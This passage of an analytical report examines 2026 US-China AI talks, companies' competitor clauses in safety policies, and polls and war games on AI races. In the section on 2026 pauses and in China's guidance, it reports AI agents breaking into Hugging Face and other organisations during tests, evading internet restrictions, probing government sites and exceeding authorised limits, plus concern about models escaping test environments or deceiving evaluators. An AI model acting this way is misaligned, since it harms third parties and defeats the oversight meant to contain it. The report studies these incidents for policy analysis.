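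The record does not clearly support David Sacks's claim that Beijing had "already rejected" a slowdown. On 14 September Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about calls to slow frontier AI development and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger America. The spokesman answered that spreading threat narratives and engaging in vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to Amodei's framing, not taking a position on any particular way of slowing down.

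Beijing had good reason to object, since Amodei wanted to combine a slower pace with the chip restrictions. A country in second place that accepted both would be agreeing to stay second, and the Baruch Plan had put the Soviet Union in a similar position. No American official has offered Beijing a slowdown without the chip restrictions, so nobody knows how it would respond. Beijing has not proposed a limit on frontier development either.

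Chinese regulators did address the danger from agents, through guidance. A national standards committee published a guide to using agents safely in July and opened consultation on a second guide, for developing them, on 18 September. On 1 September, the internet regulator called for vigilance about models that escape the closed environments in which developers test them. The committee's safety framework also covers models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves.

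China's binding rules for AI services offered to the public let regulators examine how a company trained its model, but give outside evaluators no continuing role while the model is still in the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so these rules would do little to prevent a similar accident in China. The incidents therefore gave Beijing as much reason as Washington to write new rules, but neither government had done so by December.

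### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent also said he expected the two countries to compare how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on chips rented abroad.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the chip rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

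On the day of the meeting, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. The two statements are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but not to understandings between two governments.

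Bessent gave a broad and a narrow version of the leaders' understanding on military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The broad version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. The narrow version is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An army that let AI choose its own targets in an operation that a general had ordered would violate the broad version but not the narrow one.

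VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarises the Chinese account, which includes a looser call by Xi to keep AI under human control, close to what he had said in September. The table compares the two sides.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September | Next exchange by November 2026 | Next exchange in November 2026 | Yes, by both |
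| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, by both |
| Human control, November | Humans take part in major military decisions | AI in general stays under human control | Only the Chinese version |
| Joint safety measures, November | Trump says they will create common safety mechanisms | Better communication and coordination | Only the Chinese version |

Trump mentioned the common mechanisms at a press conference on 20 November, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. This phrase cannot be assumed to be agreed text, because even the better-documented understanding on military AI is missing from the written statements.

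The 2026 understanding has a precedent. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in similar words. Bessent's version of the 2026 understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons. But the understanding is the weaker political pledge in that the 2024 statement concerns a specific decision and each side can quote the other's text.

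Neither pledge comes with verification, and the newer one seems hard to check. Satellites can't show whether a person or a machine made a decision inside a command centre, and a human can be involved in name only. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, wartime commanders may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

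### Shared danger, confidence or parity

The simplest explanation for the progress since May is that the accidents frightened both governments, but this accounts for only part of what they agreed. The September agreement supports it. In May the leaders had agreed only to talk, and in September they added a channel for reporting the kind of incident that happened in July. Bessent also listed uncontrollable agents among the subjects the two sides needed to discuss. But fear of agents doesn't explain the dialogue, which began before the accidents, or the understanding on military decisions, which would not have prevented any of the summer's incidents. It is also odd that two badly frightened governments would agree to report accidents but not to any measure that would make them rarer.

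Kyle Chan offers a different explanation. He told AFP that Trump's belief that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. After the September summit, Trump claimed a lead over China of at least a year and said he would not be putting on the brakes, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kimi K3 could have shaken his confidence in July, but preparations for the talks went ahead, perhaps because official tests soon showed how far K3 trailed the American models.

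Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because in May Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to sign an order on voluntary testing. The difference may be that talks with Beijing place no burden on American developers, while he had been told that even voluntary tests would delay their models. If so, a leader who feels safely ahead will talk to the rival but see no need for limits. Chan himself considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

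Some Chinese commentators believe instead that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. Asia Times (2026) reports that they pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. This account makes Beijing look good, and nothing Trump said in public supports it, although a president worried about falling behind would be unlikely to say so.

Chan's suggestion seems to conflict with the view that rivals reach agreements when they are roughly equal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the present gap is an obstacle. He said that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and he doubted that the relationship could support much more than the September results. The nuclear cases gave little support to the idea that a binding limit requires parity. In Stafford and Trager's model, a bargain needs a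 gap that is neither too large nor too small, but nobody can say whether the present gap is in that range.

The two views are easier to reconcile if they apply to different levels of commitment, such as talks and binding limits. A country confident in its lead risks little by talking. A country that is behind but catching up also risks little by talking, but it has reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind. Together these attitudes would lead to more meetings and no restrictions on either side's developers, which is what happened in 2026.

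Ordinary diplomacy explains the timing of the AI talks at least as well as the accidents do. Trump and Xi met three times in seven months while their officials negotiated over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, and both governments needed results to announce at each summit. The September list that includes the AI dialogue also welcomes two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" in Shenzhen after his party's losses in the midterm elections. If the trade truce breaks down, the AI talks could end too, however dangerous agents become. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks the scandal over Nvidia chips has already made safety talks less likely, because Beijing no longer knows whom in Washington to talk to.

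A Chinese model that matched the best American ones would help distinguish between these explanations. If American confidence has been driving the talks, Washington would probably lose interest in them. If parity makes agreement more likely, the two sides would probably start to discuss actual limits.

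## How AI companies change their own commitments when competitors advance

While governments mostly avoided binding limits on frontier AI, the leading developers published their own. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). These commitments are voluntary, because a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. But each version is dated, and several contain a clause about careless competitors, so we can see in the text how competition affects what a company promises.

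### Promises with an exception for competitors

These clauses create a conditional commitment, in which a company promises a safeguard unless a competitor goes ahead without it. The most detailed is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates new kinds of risk.

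OpenAI's policy says that it may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

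Kimi K3 is a useful test case because its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. But it is unclear whether K3 reached the High level, which can mean automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", because the network in the official tests had no active defenders. If K3 did reach that level, OpenAI could easily keep its own safeguards more protective than K3's. The condition about overall risk would restrain OpenAI more, because weakening the safeguards on its stronger models would give attackers abilities that K3 lacked.

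Anthropic (2023) at first wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Its only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed a much broader exception. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly warned that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on what other companies did. It recommended these safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company applied them.

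| Policy | What a competitor does | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Risks an imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective |
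| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

A capability demonstration could trigger Anthropic's 2025 clause more easily than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has acted, but Anthropic could respond to a competitor that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. A convincing demonstration might show that a competitor was on track before that competitor had released anything.

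### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to test a model for signs of the next level at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. If a model showed those signs before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

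Anthropic replaced this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy introduced public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It still includes a firm promise to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

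| Anthropic's position | Promise in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak safety measures is close behind or ahead | No specific promise to delay |

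Anthropic's duty to delay applies only when there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A competitor's striking demonstration can end that duty by undermining the evidence, even if the model later proves overrated. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts this behaviour, because the leading team in its model gives up safety as a competitor closes the gap.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it was still free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations. This makes a pause more likely than the table suggests, but Anthropic could decide against one without breaking its policy.

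### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds. The models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the US government had come to prioritise competitiveness over safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model's parameters "currently not possible".

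The new policy also explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic did not name a particular release as the cause. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". The May 2025 footnote also shows that it had been considering such an exception for at least nine months. Competition in general therefore influenced the new policy, but there is no good evidence that a single demonstration did.

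The best argument against the change comes from the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic foresaw that other companies might be reckless, refused to treat this as an excuse, and promised to prepare financially. Competitors, employees and governments have less reason to rely on a company's pledge if the company abandons it when keeping it looks expensive.

One defence is that Anthropic's old pledge was too rigid. A board member wrote that the company should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A better defence is that Anthropic could have kept the wording but made it meaningless by choosing easy definitions for the higher safety levels, which it had never fully defined. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

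Even where pausing alone would make the world less safe, that doesn't justify the standard of proof Anthropic chose. The company could have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless competitor was about to overtake it. Instead, it must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about them.

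Anthropic's new policy makes it harder to use competition as an excuse in private. If the company goes ahead partly because competitors' models are also dangerous, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

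A published policy reveals little about how the company reached a decision. It doesn't show who objected, what investors wanted or whether a product deadline mattered. Companies sometimes admit to failures, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of some tests. But a company chooses what to disclose, and outsiders can rarely check whether it withheld something worse.

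### How one release could loosen several pledges

A competitor clause usually applies to any other frontier developer, so one careless release could trigger several companies' clauses at once. The effect could also spread from one company to the next. A company might dismiss a small foreign developer as irrelevant, but it would find OpenAI harder to ignore if OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response to that developer.

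How a company changes its commitments when competitors advance depends heavily on how it measures marginal risk, the extra danger its model adds to the danger from everyone else's. Suppose a careless release creates a 5% chance of a disaster, and four other companies then loosen their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but the total rises to 9%. Each contribution also looks smaller than the last because the existing risk is higher. The first company to loosen raises the risk by a fifth, from 5% to 6%, while the fourth raises it by an eighth, from 8% to 9%.

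OpenAI instructs its safety advisers to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, which could let one company's risky release justify another's. OpenAI's ban on meaningfully increasing the overall risk should limit this problem, but only if the advisers also consider how other companies might respond. Anthropic originally refused to count competitors' models, which avoided the problem but held the company to a standard that others might ignore.

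### Conditional clauses as offers

A conditional clause can also encourage restraint. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles a player's strategy in a trust dilemma. The promise raises a competitor's confidence that Anthropic will comply, perhaps above the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example.

The offer depends on strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one careless company can cancel it. If all developers made the same offer, they could also wait indefinitely for one another to go first. Anthropic's more modest promise avoids some of these difficulties. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

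Companies have already copied one another's less burdensome safety measures. Anthropic says some competitors now use filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. But Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and the competitors might have built such filters anyway.

### From the Seoul commitments to embedded evaluators

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to identify which risks they would consider unacceptable and to plan what they would do if a model posed one. The signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

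That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concludes from the similar wording of the two texts that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. Both include adversarial testing and openness about what models can do. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models but puts less emphasis on risk limits. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to avoid looking too restrictive while it was promoting AI for economic growth.

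DeepSeek signed the pledge a month before it released R1, so the reaction to R1 can't explain the pledge. The pledge shows that companies on both sides of a rivalry will make similar promises when those promises require little of them. It may also lead to law. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised it, and Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

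The proposals of September 2026 went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. AI company employees also circulated a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which could pressure their employers but not bind them.

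OpenAI matched a commitment to outside scrutiny, not to slowing down. Still, conditional promises are weak mainly because a company rarely knows how careful its competitors are, and embedded evaluators could help with that. Evaluators inside both companies could tell each whether the other was keeping its promises, if they could report without revealing trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty with military inspections.

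The September promises do not show that the evaluators have started work. The companies could resolve this question by naming the evaluators and stating which models they can examine and what they may publish.

### Accidents, not competitors, led to the 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, despite the argument that no company can pause alone. The table draws on the companies' posts and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

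| Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training aimed at releasing its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this type, until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
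| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had evaded internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits |

None of these accounts cites a competitor as the cause. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's own agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that did not depend on what Anthropic or a Chinese developer did.

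The pauses are good evidence that a company will interrupt its work after a demonstration of danger inside its own laboratory, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay while competitors advanced. Both companies had accidents that summer, so neither was pausing while its main American competitor carried on as normal. Both also kept releasing models. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Competition could have affected how long the pauses lasted even if it did not cause them, but the companies' public explanations don't show whether it did.

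OpenAI's release of Astra also tested its written rules. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began rolling it out two days later, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. Changing the rules because of its own accident would differ from using the competitor clause, which would require OpenAI to announce that another developer had acted without comparable safeguards.

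### How law can make these promises binding

A legislature can make a voluntary policy binding by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and fining those that don't follow them, as California's SB 53 does. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The frameworks influenced these laws even though Anthropic later weakened the commitments in its own.

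Companies can separate the promises a regulator can enforce from those they want to be free to change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document, includes practices that OpenAI says go "beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise has a *Frontier Compliance Framework* alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A regulator may therefore be able to punish a company for breaking its compliance plan but not for abandoning a more ambitious promise to pause.

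Enforcement could also make companies promise less, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. A legislature can limit this by setting minimum safeguards itself and forbidding exceptions based on a competitor's conduct.

Contracts are another way to make safeguards binding. Anthropic's 2023 policy required agreements that hold companies distributing its models to the same or similar safety measures. These agreements let Anthropic enforce safeguards against its distributors, but they don't give the public a way to make Anthropic pause.

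Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, under national rules that governments try to harmonise. If one country imposed the same safeguards on every company selling there, those companies would have less reason to make exceptions because of one another. They could still cite a competitor abroad as a reason, particularly one that releases open-weight models.

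## Surveys, survey experiments and simulated crises

Laws and company policies record what people decided, but not what they would have decided if no rival had advanced. Researchers have looked for evidence on this by polling the public, randomly varying what people read before they answer survey questions, and asking people to act out a crisis.

### Polls on safety and speed

In spring 2025, about three months after DeepSeek released R1, Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of American adults whether the government should prioritize rules for AI or faster development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible at the expense of such rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats,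 88% supported keeping the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

In the same poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have held both views. These people chose the rules when the two aims conflicted.

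The poll is weaker evidence of support for binding commitments than it looks. The word "maintain" implies that rules already exist, but the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. The question also combined AI safety with data security and didn't mention any particular rule, so someone who wanted better protection for their medical records could give the same answer as someone who wanted licences for frontier models. It didn't mention China either.

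Support was lower when the rules sounded stricter. In March 2025, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules, even if that increased the risks.

A year later, the same company asked 2,702 registered voters a question that raised the possibility of China taking the lead. A majority still preferred stricter rules, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Among Republicans, more supported regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, a majority in every party had supported stricter domestic rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. Mentioning China may have reduced Republican support, but the year and the rest of the wording had also changed.

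Pollsters with a point of view can word a question to push answers in either direction. In June 2024, before R1's release, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours caution, asked respondents to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution. But the institute described caution in the question as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it sound like a way to beat rivals as well.

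America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group linked to the former Republican speaker Newt Gingrich, asked people about the speed of AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. This suggests that a warning about China can change opinion, but the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without the warning. Some people may have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted.

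| Poll | Choice offered | For safety | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | A careful approach, or being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% in each party | – |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules, or fewer rules to promote innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Maintaining rules, or the fastest development | 80% | 9% |
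| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority | – |
| America's New Majority Project | The fastest development, after a warning about China | – | 33%, up from 19% |

Even after the warning, two-thirds of that last group did not choose the fastest development. Respondents to the same poll were much more sceptical about treaties, and 74% of them, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. These views are compatible because domestic safety tests don't depend on Chinese compliance.

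Respondents favour caution when polls don't mention a rival. In July 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. The voters wanted slower development than the researchers did, and more than half of each group thought international bodies should manage the risks. The researchers may not be typical of their field, because only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part.

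### Did the demonstrations change public opinion?

To measure the effect of R1, Mythos or Kimi K3, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and after the release. None of the pollsters in the table did this. The June 2024 poll came before R1 and the two polls of spring 2025 came after it, but their questions differ too much to compare. Change Research finished its 2026 poll on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, so that poll is useful mainly as a baseline.

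The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came closer. It asked the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with about 1,300 people each time, according to its *AI W38 Topline*. In the first round, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. With samples of this size, a change of less than about four points could plausibly be due to chance. A larger change could still have come from Trump's June order or the suspension of Fable 5 rather than from Mythos itself.

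Opinion was also changing gradually for other reasons. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. At that rate, a poll taken after a Chinese release would probably show more concern than one taken a year earlier, whatever the release revealed.

A more basic reason to doubt that these releases changed many minds is that few Americans thought the United States led in AI, even just after Mythos had given experts strong evidence that it did. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, after Mythos and before K3, in which 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were equal and 33% weren't sure. K3 could hardly shock people who already believed China was ahead. If a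 demonstration changes policy, it probably does so through officials, investors and journalists who follow the technology closely.

The Pew survey also shows that how competitive the public looks depends on which answers pollsters combine. Pew's headline figure is the 43% who consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Adding the 34% who consider it somewhat important gives 77%, almost the same as Gallup's 79% from the year before.

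Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. The finding is only a correlation, though it fits the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a warning can speed up a race. People in all nine countries were least willing to support weapons that kill without human control.

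### Experiments with messages about a race

An experiment can separate a message's effect from that of other events in the same month because researchers choose at random who reads it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early one on 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). One group read an article urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. A second read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, a third read an appeal to use AI for the good of all humanity, and a control group read none of these.

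Everyone then rated two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened an arms race. The other was to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Most of the messages made little difference, but the warning about war reduced support for military investment.

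This is modest evidence that people respond more to danger than to national rivalry. The nationalist message may have failed because people had already heard it. Zhang and Dafoe told everyone, including the control group, that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people who had never heard of a race would answer. It also predates ChatGPT, and it tested attitudes to weapons and cooperation, not to a law binding American developers.

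Neither this experiment nor any of the polls tested reactions to an actual demonstration by a rival. An article about a race is a poor substitute because a demonstration brings new evidence of what the rival can do. A demonstration also brings weeks of news coverage and lobbying, whereas the effect of a single message may wear off quickly. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber et al., 2011) found that advertisements in a Texas election had strong effects that soon faded.

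### Intelligence Rising

Simulated crises are more demanding than polls because participants have to make a series of decisions and deal with other players' responses. The largest published set of AI race simulations comes from a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

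Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to use its research capacity, without knowing what the others will do. It can keep these choices secret. The facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. Teams learn of a rival's breakthrough when the rival publishes its research or their own spies find out, and sometimes the facilitator announces a discovery made outside the four teams. The game ends with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

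Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies, think tanks and insurers, and many students. At least 39 games had some players who worked in AI or were training to. Most players came from Europe and North America.

When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety mattered while neglecting it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as one would expect from Katzke and Futerman's argument. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Facilitators almost always gave teams a last chance to delay an AI system they had not shown to be safe, and no team took it.

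Good outcomes almost always followed coordination between governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification. Pausing before the most advanced stage also helped. Agreements drafted hurriedly near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or war. A rival's late breakthrough therefore seems to make players want a deal when too little time remains to make one that lasts.

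The game is more useful for suggesting what could happen than for estimating how often it would. The three facilitators who reported these patterns also designed the game, and they filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed it so that companies would outpace governments that failed to plan ahead, and so that AI would advance faster than they expected it to in reality. Those choices partly explain the frequent racing. Players also know when the game is about to end, so a team can cheat in the last turn without fearing retaliation, whereas real governments have to deal with each other afterwards.

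Many players had studied arguments about AI races, so when they attacked whoever was ahead, they may have been acting out a theory they had read. They usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but most of the players were Western, so their portrayal is weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

### RAND's exercises and the officials who played

In RAND's two-hour exercises, players advise an imaginary American president. By late 2025 RAND had run 52 of them using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven. That is about 13 players per session.

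*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to a rival's demonstration. Players first hear from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that an American company says it has already built AGI and wants the government's help.

Players disagreed mainly about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response. Everyone had received the same news, so their disagreement came from beliefs they brought with them or formed in discussion. Predd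 and colleagues don't count how many players took each side.

Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, which would help American companies whether or not China succeeded. They also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims quickly. But the first piece of news was a secret report of a Chinese plan, and China had not shown that it could build anything, so the scenario tests how people respond to a rival's ambition, which is easier to dismiss than a working model.

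RAND has also run scenarios about accidents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of "Robot Insurgency" in *Infinite Potential*. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, cover ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Comparing these with "Two Moonshots" would not reliably show whether danger leads to more restraint than rivalry, because the scenarios differ in much more than the presence of a rival, and a pandemic that has already begun calls for different decisions from a Chinese plan.

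Officials and legislators have taken part in similar exercises, though not on this question. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that put 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in the role of cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the crisis, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and there was no foreign rival to catch up with.

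CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise held on 21 July 2026, days after the release of the Chinese model K3. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The participants were real lawmakers and the reaction to K3 was still under way, but the exercise concerned cyber defence, and nobody asked them whether they would now impose binding commitments on American developers.

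### What a direct test would look like

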